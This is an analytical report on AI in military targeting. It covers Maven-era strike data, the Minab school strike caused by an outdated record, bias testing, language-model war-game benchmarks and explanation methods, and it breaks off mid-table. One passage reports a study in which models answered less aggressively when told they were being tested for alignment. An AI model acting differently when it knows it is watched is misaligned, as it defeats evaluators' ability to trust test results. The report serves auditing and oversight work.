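Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 reflect a higher toll per strike.

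The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven of 64 strikes, or about nine, to one in five of 153, or about 31. With numbers this small, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17, so chance alone could produce the difference.

The rules of engagement had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The looser rules therefore applied throughout the second period but only at the end of the first. Even without Maven, they could have increased the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. The Intercept itself cites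 these changes, along with greater use of private contractors.

Strike numbers in later years also suggest that policy and ground fighting strongly affect how often the US strikes. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts only 48 American strikes in Somalia during President Biden's four years, when the Pentagon was expanding Maven, and at least 207 in the first year and a half or so of Trump's second term. It attributes part of the 2025 peak to air support for a ground offensive against Islamic State. Strikes on that group can't explain much of the earlier rise, because US forces first struck it in Somalia in November 2017 and did so only 15 times before January 2025.

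Where and when the strikes took place could also matter. A separate investigation of 884 air operations in four countries, which also used Airwars data, found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. In Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, the former Pentagon official Wes Bryant explains that a target is often easier to find at home at night, when relatives are there too. If the campaign in Somalia shifted toward towns or night raids after 2017, deaths per strike could have risen for that reason, but the totals do not separate this effect from other causes.

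Maven's arrival at a base also doesn't mean that troops used it. Kraus recounts that some special operators in Somalia disconnected the early software. The 153 later strikes therefore probably include some that involved no AI. Shabibi notes in *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the article, that the number of strikes Maven aided in Iraq and Syria also remains classified.

This does not rule out the possibility that Maven increased civilian harm. One of its aims was to find more targets faster, and if it succeeded, some of the additional strikes may have resulted from the software. Deaths per strike would then understate the harm, because that rate does not account for strikes that would not have happened without Maven. The evidence supports The Intercept's more modest conclusion that nothing in these figures shows AI making strikes safer for civilians, but it cannot show that AI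 made them more dangerous.

A better comparison would be between AI-assisted strikes and strikes made without AI in the same months, under the same rules, in similar places and at similar times of day. The Pentagon could make that comparison only if it recorded whether AI had helped to find the target of each strike. It could then also test a Palantir spokesperson's claim, quoted in Bot Mutiny, that Maven's technology is "critical" to protecting civilians in war.

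## The Minab school strike: an old record that passed every review

At al-Qaim, the military couldn't say whether software had helped find the target. Much more is known about Minab, a town in southern Iran, where the central fault was an outdated database entry. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the town's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. US targeting records still listed the building as part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

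### The evidence for what happened

Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes teachers phoning parents to collect their children after bombs began falling on Tehran around 9:40 that morning. Hundreds of pupils were probably still inside the school. One father took his son away and heard the explosions about ten minutes later. The strikes hit at least five buildings in the compound. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers.

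The evidence that the missiles were American is also strong. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. Iran's state broadcaster displayed fragments that looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but these are weaker evidence because, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, nobody could confirm where they had landed. Officials say two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press could not verify that number.

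Almost everything known about what happened inside the military comes from unnamed officials. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based partly on interviews with people directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. CNN had three sources for a separate report in July. Many other articles summarize one of these two, so the volume of coverage makes the claims look better confirmed than they are.

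By early December, the Pentagon had still not released the inquiry's report, despite pressure from Congress. A general from outside Central Command, which carried out the strike, submitted the report in April, and the command has held it since. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to wait until after the elections. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that by early July nobody had ordered the in-depth intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review. The US has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, although UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider it a war crime.

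### The building changed and the record did not

Outsiders can date the conversion from satellite images. The table combines the images that news organizations examined with what unnamed officials said about US records. Some of the table's information comes from Antena 3's Romanian version of *CNN*'s July story.

| Date | On the ground | In US targeting records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base share one compound | Military site |
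| 2016 | A fence and a separate entrance | Military site |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a soccer pitch, play markings | Military site |
| 2019 | The building looks like a school to an analyst | Military site; the analyst's note is in another system |
| After 2019 | The school is in use | Military site, after several reviews |
| December 2025 | Dozens of people, apparently playing in the yard | Military site |

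The analyst's note is among the officials' better-supported claims, because Bloomberg, CNN, the Associated Press and The New York Times all reported some version of it. InoSMI's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of Bloomberg's first report on the note, reports that it had no effect because the analyst entered it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. At least two systems in which analysts record what they see in images have never been connected to that database.

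An auditor with no knowledge of AI could have found this fault at any time from 2019 by sampling notes that report a change of use, looking up each site in the target database, and counting the entries nobody had corrected.

Connecting the systems might not have been enough to save the school. Staff reviewed the site repeatedly after 2019 without changing the label, which suggests that each note also needs someone responsible for either correcting the entry or explaining why not. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already pointed out wider, long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The official database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries, and its replacement is years late.

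Checking the target against public sources would have been another chance to catch the error. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites a Reuters finding that the school appeared in Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts now hope for an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. Software could list every school, clinic and mosque within a few hundred meters of each target and send the list to a person. At Minab, this would have shown a school next to a naval base, which is a good reason to examine each building separately.

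An enemy could add a false school to a public map to protect a barracks, so a match should lead to a closer look rather than automatic removal from the target list. Public maps also have gaps, so the absence of a match proves very little.

### Old records on a new target list

In late February the Pentagon wanted strikes that would paralyze Iran's military before it could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials told Bloomberg that the order for such an assault had shortened the time for finalizing targets. Staff once needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and check how they fitted an operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes.

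Someone entered the Minab site into Maven under its old label, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. The public accounts do not show whether the software's ranking or a planner's choice put it on that list.

Meanwhile, analysts were trying to update thousands of records. According to CNN's sources, they began with mobile targets and the sites that most threatened American forces, such as missile positions and aircraft. They left fixed sites for last because those don't move, although a building's use can change. Planners had put this building on the list for the opening day, so analysts weren't updating records in the order that forces would strike. A simple query on the eve of the war for first-day targets without a recent update should have returned the school.

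CNN's sources say this kind of warning already existed. MIDB and its intended replacement both flagged the Iranian records as needing an update before use, and a senior officer had to approve any such target before it went on the list. Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings to save time. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one of them calling the school's record "obviously old info."

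If that is true, the age check worked and people overrode it. To assess such a safeguard, an auditor would need to know how often officers approved old records, since the warning was only a formality if they approved 300 out of 300. The auditor would also need to know how long officers took and what reasons they gave.

Commanders would have an argument for overriding a strict rule against striking on old records. Starting in 2017, intelligence staff took more than a year to refresh the critical information on several thousand outdated targets in North Korea. In Iran, such a rule would have meant either a later war or far fewer strikes on the first day, and fewer strikes might have left Iran more able to hit back. But that argument is weak for an individual site like this one, because any recent image of the building would have shown a fence, a separate entrance and a painted playground.

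The New York Times reported that the targeting staff used seven-year-old images. Images from 2019 would probably have shown the school, since the pitch and markings were visible in 2018. If the report is right, the age of the images does not fully explain the mistake. Someone could have taken the school in the images for a naval facility because the record already called it one.

### Reviewers who had already seen the label

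Targets normally pass through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, target planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. When data from the Defense Intelligence Agency is old, officers are supposed to check it against recent imagery. Albergotti's sources, who include former military leaders, describe another check 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can request a detailed comparison of old and new images using computer vision. The sources did not know whether anyone had requested one before the Minab strike.

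There is also an optional procedure called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

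The New Indian Express, summarizing Bloomberg's findings, says that confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. This is understandable, because most of the reviewers were answering other questions. A lawyer asked whether US forces could lawfully attack an IRGC naval building, and a planner asked which weapon would destroy it, so both could answer correctly and the missile could still hit a school.

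An example shows how much protection this removes. Suppose four reviewers examine each target, and each alone would miss 30 percent of wrong labels. If their mistakes are independent, all four would miss about 0.8 percent (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or eight of every 1,000 wrong labels. If the last three simply trust the first, 300 would get through, though the paperwork would show the same four approvals.

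A review by someone who has not seen the label addresses this directly. An analyst receives coordinates and a current image, but not the site's name or category, and writes down what the building appears to be. A second person compares the answer with the record. At ten minutes per site, reviewing 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for each member of a team of 20, which was feasible even in the last week of February.

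Such an analyst could still have been wrong. The school lay within the same outer walls as the base, according to the Associated Press, and some military bases have sports fields. But an answer of "school" or "unsure" would have been enough to hold the target back for a closer look.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams once did work close to this. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who might be present and suggested less dangerous ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in all, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. ProPublica reported that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts for the Iran campaign, so the team may have had more than one person when the war began.

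According to the officials, no one on the team reviewed the Minab site. They blame both the cuts and a decision to leave the team out of planning, so restoring the posts alone might have changed nothing. The review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials were unsure whether it would have raised doubts about the site.

Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's civilian protection center, told the Associated Press that the teams' no-strike list of schools, hospitals and other protected sites was well known to be out of date. The cuts at the center then stopped its work on updating the list, so checking the target against it might have meant comparing one old database with another.

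### The dispute over AI's part

Early suspicion fell on Claude, which was running inside Maven at the time. In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common kind of human error in war.

Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that the compound was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, while the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. People missed the new walls, and they either missed the public information about the school or didn't add it to the database. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information. Nobody appears to have tested that claim, and the Air Force program that failed after a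 change of sensor is a reason to be cautious about it.

Six months later, officials involved in the inquiry gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. They said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

Palantir replied that neither the data in Maven nor the detection of "intelligence deficiencies" was its responsibility. It also said that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the data, and that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the staff had been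 counting on a check the software did not yet perform.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines imply. The officials in March addressed whether software had created the error, those in September explained why people had failed to catch it, and Palantir described what it had agreed to supply. Someone who skips a check because they believe the software does it has made a human error, but it would not have happened without the software.

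All of them also have interests to protect. Military staff under investigation may prefer to blame a tool, several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and the company wants to keep its largest customers. The strongest evidence for blaming people and data is the record's history. Reviewers left the wrong label in place for almost seven years, when they had no war to prepare for, and reliance on Maven cannot explain that. It may explain why nobody looked harder in the final days, but the public evidence for this comes from officials whose report outsiders cannot read.

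The two main accounts also differ. Bloomberg's sources describe staff who waited for Maven to flag old data, while CNN's describe commanders who set aside warnings about old data. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in the databases but not on the Maven screens that most staff used, or if different people saw them. Logs of what each user saw would resolve the difference.

Auditors could also have looked for the misplaced trust before the war by asking 20 users which checks Maven performed on its data and comparing their answers with the technical specification. If half the users had believed that Maven caught outdated records, the command would have known that the system needed either a check for them or a clear warning.

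### Why testing the model would have missed the school

Suppose an auditor in January 2026 has full access to Maven's models but not to the databases behind them. To test the ranking function, the auditor enters 1,000 sites and asks experts whether the order makes sense. An IRGC naval facility near the Strait of Hormuz ranks high, and the experts agree that it should. The software has done what its builders intended with the information it received.

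Measuring accuracy would also miss the fault if the auditor took the correct answers from the target database, because the Minab building would count as a correctly identified military site. Checking Lavender against the phone records behind its scores would have the same flaw. Testing an image detector would probably miss the fault too, because the label was already in the file and there is no public evidence that anyone ran a detector on this building.

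An auditor could have tested the software for a related weakness by entering the same site twice, once with a record from 2012 and once with a record from 2026, and checking whether Maven ranked them differently or displayed a warning. If it did neither, the auditor would have known that users had to check the age of records themselves. But the test would not have shown which records were wrong.

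The same failure has happened without such software. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered as the workforce was "spread thin".

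To catch the Minab fault, an audit would have had to check the records as well as the software. Suppose 3 percent of the fixed sites on a list of 1,000 have the wrong label. An auditor who compares the records of 100 randomly chosen sites with current images has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error, because the chance that all 100 are correct is roughly 0.97 to the power of 100, or 5 percent. One error found before the war would have been enough to show Central Command that its list was unsafe. The sample would have had only a 10 percent chance of including the school, so the command would still have had to check the other 900 sites before striking them.

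## Testing targeting systems for bias

An auditor who checks a random sample of a target list can estimate how many entries are wrong without learning who is most at risk from the errors. The errors may fall mostly on one ethnic group, one province or people who don't own phones, so the auditor must first decide which groups to compare.

Laura Bruun and Marta Bo wrote *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025, after a workshop with 15 experts from government, industry, universities, civil society and the Red Cross. They define bias in military AI as an unintended inclination toward or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. A detector that fails in snow makes a systematic error, but that error counts as bias under their definition only if one population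 bears the extra risk. Most of their targeting examples are hypothetical, so they illustrate how bias could arise but not how often it does.

### How bias enters a system

Training data reflect the society that produced them. If news media publish more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones, a system trained on those pictures may mark Black people as threats more often. Some groups may be almost absent from the data. Software trained on few images of wheelchairs may fail to detect a person in a wheelchair near a target.

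Labels can add bias even when the images are representative, because a person decides what each image shows. If the people labeling drone video mark every group of young men with rifles as fighters, the system will learn that pattern and apply it to hunters, or to men firing into the air at a celebration. An army can come to treat men of fighting age as combatants in this way without anyone writing it down as a rule. The reported inclusion of ministry employees in Lavender's training data is a similar problem.

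Design choices can also introduce bias. Developers often can't directly measure, for example, whether someone belongs to an armed group, so they use a measurable proxy. In a shorter article about their report, Bruun and Bo describe a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers may commonly use them. Workshop participants also discussed a weapon that holds fire when it detects raised arms but could attack people who signal surrender in another way.

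A system can also become biased after delivery, as the population changes. According to SIPRI, the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to 30 percent during a conflict, so a model of civilian movement built on prewar data becomes less accurate. Software that learns from its users can also pick up their prejudices. If analysts approve weak matches in one district that they would reject elsewhere, the system will learn to propose more weak matches there.

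### From a skewed output to an unlawful attack

Three rules in the law of armed conflict bear on these faults. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm.

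The prepaid-phone rule threatens distinction because it can make a migrant worker a target, while overlooking civilians threatens proportionality. Suppose software estimates the number of people near a weapons store by counting active phones. If it counts four but misses ten residents without phones, the commander weighs the strike against less than a third of the civilians at risk. Even a careful commander could then approve an attack that would be disproportionate given the true number.

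*Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection center developed a "civilian environment layer" and an AI assistant for Maven. The Pentagon says that validating information about civilian surroundings took 97 percent less time in an Army exercise. As Shoker and Dorsey point out, that figure measures speed rather than accuracy. An auditor would need to know which kinds of people the layer tends to miss.

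The legality of an attack based on a biased output depends largely on whether the armed forces could reasonably have foreseen the error and what they did to prevent it. SIPRI points out that armed forces can breach their duty to take precautions without intending to, and that negligence may be enough. Excluding a population group from the data could be evidence of negligence. Bruun and Bo therefore argue that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice.

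Experts disagree about how specific a target profile must be. Some think broad profiles based on age, sex or behavior conflict with the duty to assess each person individually, while others think the law gives armed forces wide discretion. That discretion would not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable, systematic errors. A test that measures errors by group can provide evidence that the errors are systematic and were foreseeable.

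### Testing by group and place

Suppose a detector wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles in region A as military and 6 percent in region B. The table shows how its overall false-positive rate for 1,000 civilian vehicles changes with the mix of regions.

| Where the vehicles are | Wrongly marked in A | Wrongly marked in B | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 90% from A | 18 of 900 | 6 of 100 | 2.4% |
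| In use, half from each | 10 of 500 | 30 of 500 | 4% |
| In use, all from B | None | 60 of 1,000 | 6% |

Forces operating equally in both regions would get two-thirds more false positives than they expected, even if the developers truthfully reported 2.4 percent and the software worked exactly as it did in the test. Three-quarters of all the false positives would be in region B. Auditors can calculate the overall rate for any mix of regions if they have the separate rates, which they cannot recover from the 2.4 percent alone.

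*BAID* (2025), a benchmark for civilian software that detects AI-written text, also found that good overall scores could hide substantial gaps between groups of writers.

Even with equal false-positive rates, a detector's marks can be less reliable in one region than in another. Suppose the developers reduce the rate to 2 percent in both regions, and the detector finds 90 percent of military vehicles in each. If 10 percent of vehicles in A are military, about 83 percent of its marks there are correct. If only 1 percent are military in B, about 31 percent are correct. A civilian driver faces the same risk of being wrongly marked in either region, but an analyst should trust a mark in B far less. An auditor therefore has to report both the false-positive rate and the share of marks that are correct for each region.

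An auditor can test a language model for bias by changing one detail in a prompt and checking whether the answer changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes pairs of prompts that describe, for example, the same medical patient with a different age, gender or ethnicity. In targeting, the pair could be two copies of an intelligence summary that differ only in the name of the village.

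SIPRI suggests adding such tests to legal weapons reviews. It also reports that some technical experts think machine-learning systems are too opaque to audit adequately. Group testing partly avoids that problem, since the auditor needs only inputs, outputs and correct answers.

### Why war makes these tests hard

In war, auditors often lack correct answers to test a system against or, as in the Lavender check, get them from the army under examination. If an army records every man of fighting age it kills as a combatant, a test based on its records will find no false positives among those men. Auditors need evidence from outside the targeting process, such as hospital records, witnesses or later investigations, and they will rarely have it for more than a fraction of strikes.

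Differences between small groups are hard to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 6 percent, at the usual significance level, an auditor needs roughly 370 civilian cases from each region. Collecting that many may be feasible for vehicles, but probably not for wheelchair users filmed by drones. Testing many groups raises the chance of finding a difference that isn't real. If an auditor compares 20 groups and none of them really differs, there is still about a 64 percent chance that at least one will appear to.

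To measure errors among a religious minority, an army must first record who belongs to that minority. Experts cited by SIPRI warn that collecting more representative data can mean more surveillance of local people.

The other side also adapts. Suppose 100 fighters and 100 civilians in a town use prepaid phones, and a system marks all of them as fighters, so half of its marks are correct. If 90 of the fighters switch to other phones, the same rule marks 10 fighters and 100 civilians, and 91 percent of its marks are wrong. An auditor tracking only the false-positive rate would miss this, because the share of civilians the system marks has not changed.

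Test results can go out of date even if the enemy does nothing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how well 240 documented testing practices suit AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and can keep a memory. Such a system may behave differently from one week to the next without an announced update. The paper proposes giving test evidence an expiry date and making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Moving a system to another region should also prompt a new bias test.

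### Three language models in a simulated air war

Researchers can test public language models without access to military secrets. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises to see what targets such models would choose. In each simulation, a single model played six unnamed nations for 14 turns. Each nation could choose up to three of 30 actions per turn, from diplomacy to airstrikes. The scenario varied only in its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played ten simulations per region.

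Drinkall counted strikes on civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps, as apparent violations of the principle of distinction. Strikes on dual-use sites, which serve both civilian and military purposes, were legally ambiguous. To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall gave strikes on each type of civilian or dual-use site a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three historical events. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 casualties, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210.

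| | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| 95 percent interval | 2.03 to 4.91 | 0.41 to 2.59 | 0.11 to 1.69 |
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |

Every model chose some civilian strikes, but these were rare even for LLaMA-3.1 because a simulation allowed up to 252 choices (6 × 14 × 3). The number of civilian strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The average casualty figure per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, an increase that a test of a single decision would miss.

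The evidence for regional bias was weak. Region had no significant effect on civilian strikes. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 percent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. The study ran only ten simulations for each model and region, so it could easily have missed moderate differences, and Drinkall calls for larger samples.

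The setup may have encouraged violence, since half of the available actions were strikes. There was no human comparison, so it is unclear whether officers playing the same game would have chosen fewer civilian targets. The models also acted as governments, not as advisers. Shoker and Dorsey argue that a test should cover the model along with its data, screens, operators, command structure and time pressure. A simulation using a public model cannot establish how often a fielded system would contribute to civilian deaths.

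Even so, the simulations revealed a problem that a knowledge test might miss. A model can recognize a rule in a quiz and still choose a prohibited strike from a list of options in a crisis. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Some of the wrong answers were easy to rule out, such as one stating that the law never protects civilians killed incidentally. GPT-4o tied for the best score, 95.4 percent, although it had chosen civilian strikes in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

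### Tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models newer than Drinkall's on 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the situations that tested legal compliance, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85 percent. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31 and 38.5 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent. These scores warrant some caution because three of the tested models also did the grading, using checklists from military lawyers.

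Claude's decision-quality score fell from 0.94 in open terrain to 0.80 in cities, where more civilians are present. The three closed commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet region. The regional difference is clear, but the scenarios also differed in other ways, so this is a less clean test than changing one word in the same text.

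*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models identical nuclear crises, changing only the state in the decision-maker's role. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when that state was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States. These decisions concern escalation rather than individual targets, but the method would also work for targeting. Each version must be run several times, because a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. An auditor who ran each version once could mistake that inconsistency for bias.

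White Circle's *KillBench* (2026) comes closest to testing how a targeting system would choose among people. It required 15 models to pick one of four people who were identical except for one attribute. An unbiased model would pick each person about 25 percent of the time, but every model deviated from that for some attributes, including nationality and religion. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked people without a phone as targets about three times as often as expected by chance. Because the models had no relevant information, the experiment measured how they break ties. It does not establish how much these preferences would matter if the models also had strong evidence about each person.

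A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered their average answer from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale, and all 20 became less willing. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 once it was added. An auditor should therefore run cases in the format operators use, and check whether hinting that the case is a test changes the results.

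### When a difference is justified

Someone could object that all targeting discriminates by design. The law requires soldiers to treat combatants differently from civilians, and a weapon that searches for one type of enemy tank is biased toward that tank in the neutral sense of the word. If every difference in treatment counted as a fault, only a system that couldn't distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles would pass a bias test.

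The objection fails once the test looks for unjustified differences. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) counts skewed performance as bias when it leads to "unjustifiably different behaviours". SIPRI sets out a more detailed standard from human rights law. A distinction is arbitrary if it disadvantages people relative to others in a relevantly similar situation, rests on a characteristic such as sex or race, and has no objective and reasonable justification.

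A targeting system can treat a tank and a tractor differently because they are not in a similar situation. Two civilian drivers in regions A and B are in a similar situation, but the driver in B is three times as likely to be wrongly marked as a target. Poor training images from B would explain this difference but not justify it, because the army could collect better images or require extra checks there.

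Sex and age are harder cases because they can help predict who is a militant. If all 2,000 militants in the imaginary town of 100,000 people are among its 25,000 men of fighting age, only 8 percent of those men are militants. There is then good reason to take women off the target list because of their sex, but a man's sex is a very poor reason to keep him on it. An auditor could rerun the system without age and sex. If it still found nearly all the militants and wrongly marked far fewer civilian men, the army would have little justification for using those characteristics.

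Whether a difference is relevant can also depend on facts outside the software. Jensen and colleagues do not call the gap they found between countries bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. They say a claim of bias would need a neutral reference point. White Circle's experiment comes closer to providing one, because none of the differences between its four people could justify choosing one of them, but real targeting cases rarely allow such a comparison.

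At a United Nations event, Acheson (2025) argued in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* that AI both reproduces and amplifies human bias. This is plausible because a widely used model can repeat the same error across a whole campaign, while one analyst's prejudice affects only the cases that analyst handles. But neither Drinkall nor Jensen and colleagues had a human baseline, so their results can't show whether the models were more biased than the people they might advise. An auditor could find out by giving analysts the same paired cases.

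The law on unequal error rates is unsettled. The law of armed conflict prohibits "adverse distinction", which means discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The ban clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but SIPRI reports that lawyers and states have not settled whether it applies to choosing targets. Even if it does not, armed forces must take constant care to spare civilians. If they know from testing that their system wrongly marks civilians as targets three times as often in one region as elsewhere, using it there without extra checks would make that duty hard to meet.

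## Explanation methods, tested on models and on people

Testing by region can show that a detector wrongly marks more vehicles in one place than in another, but developers need to know why before they can fix it. An analyst judging a single mark may also want to know the reason for it. Researchers have built many methods for explaining AI outputs. They test these methods for faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation describes what produced the output, and for whether people make better decisions with explanations than without. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other.

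### DARPA's program, 2017 to 2021

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began its Explainable AI program in May 2017. Early AI systems followed logical rules, so they could list the steps behind a conclusion. Neural networks learn from examples by adjusting a very large number of internal values called weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a network reached its conclusion. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe one intended user as an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from software that searches huge collections of images and video. The software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which recommendations to pursue.

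Eleven research teams followed three broad strategies. The first was to modify neural networks to learn features people could name, or to add a component that generated explanations. The second was to use models with a readable structure, such as lists of rules. The third was to treat a finished model as a black box, vary its inputs, and build a simpler model that approximated its behavior. A twelfth team studied the psychology of explanation.

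DARPA judged explanations by their effect on users. Its evaluation plan had people do the same task with full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and an ordinary system that could not explain its outputs. The teams were to measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed the task better, and trusted the system to the right degree. An auditor could still use this design, because people may like an explanation that does not improve their decisions.

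Matt Turek of DARPA later summarized user studies with about 12,700 participants, most of them unsupervised. Participants preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and helped most when the AI was wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could also make performance worse. Turek gives no effect sizes, so his summary doesn't show how many errors the explanations prevented.

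In one of the program's studies, radiologists looked at chest images along with examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition. That is a success if the aim is to understand the software, but an analyst checking a target needs to know whether a launcher is there as well as whether the software will detect one.

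### Four explanations of one mark

Suppose the detector has marked the vehicle by the farm as a launcher with a score of 0.91, and nobody yet knows that it is a milk tanker. It has a long cylinder on its back and is parked beside an earth bank like those armies build to protect equipment.

A heat map colors the parts of the image that affected the score. In the simplest version, the software treats the score as a function f(x) of the pixel values x and calculates the gradient ∂f/∂x, which is how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 3 and 0.5, the score is six times as sensitive to the first input as to the second. A variant called GradCAM uses larger features from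 one of the network's later layers instead of single pixels. On the tanker, it might produce a red patch over the cylinder and a fainter one over the earth bank.

The gradient describes the effect of a tiny change. It doesn't tell the analyst what the score would have been without the earth bank.

Feature attribution addresses that by dividing the score among parts of the image. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The Shapley value of feature i is:

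φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the detector's score when only the features in S are visible, so the last bracket is how much the score rises when i joins them. The fraction weights each set by how often it would come before i if someone added the features in random order. Suppose the detector gives these scores:

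| Visible in the image | Score for "launcher" |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.05 |
| Cylinder only | 0.55 |
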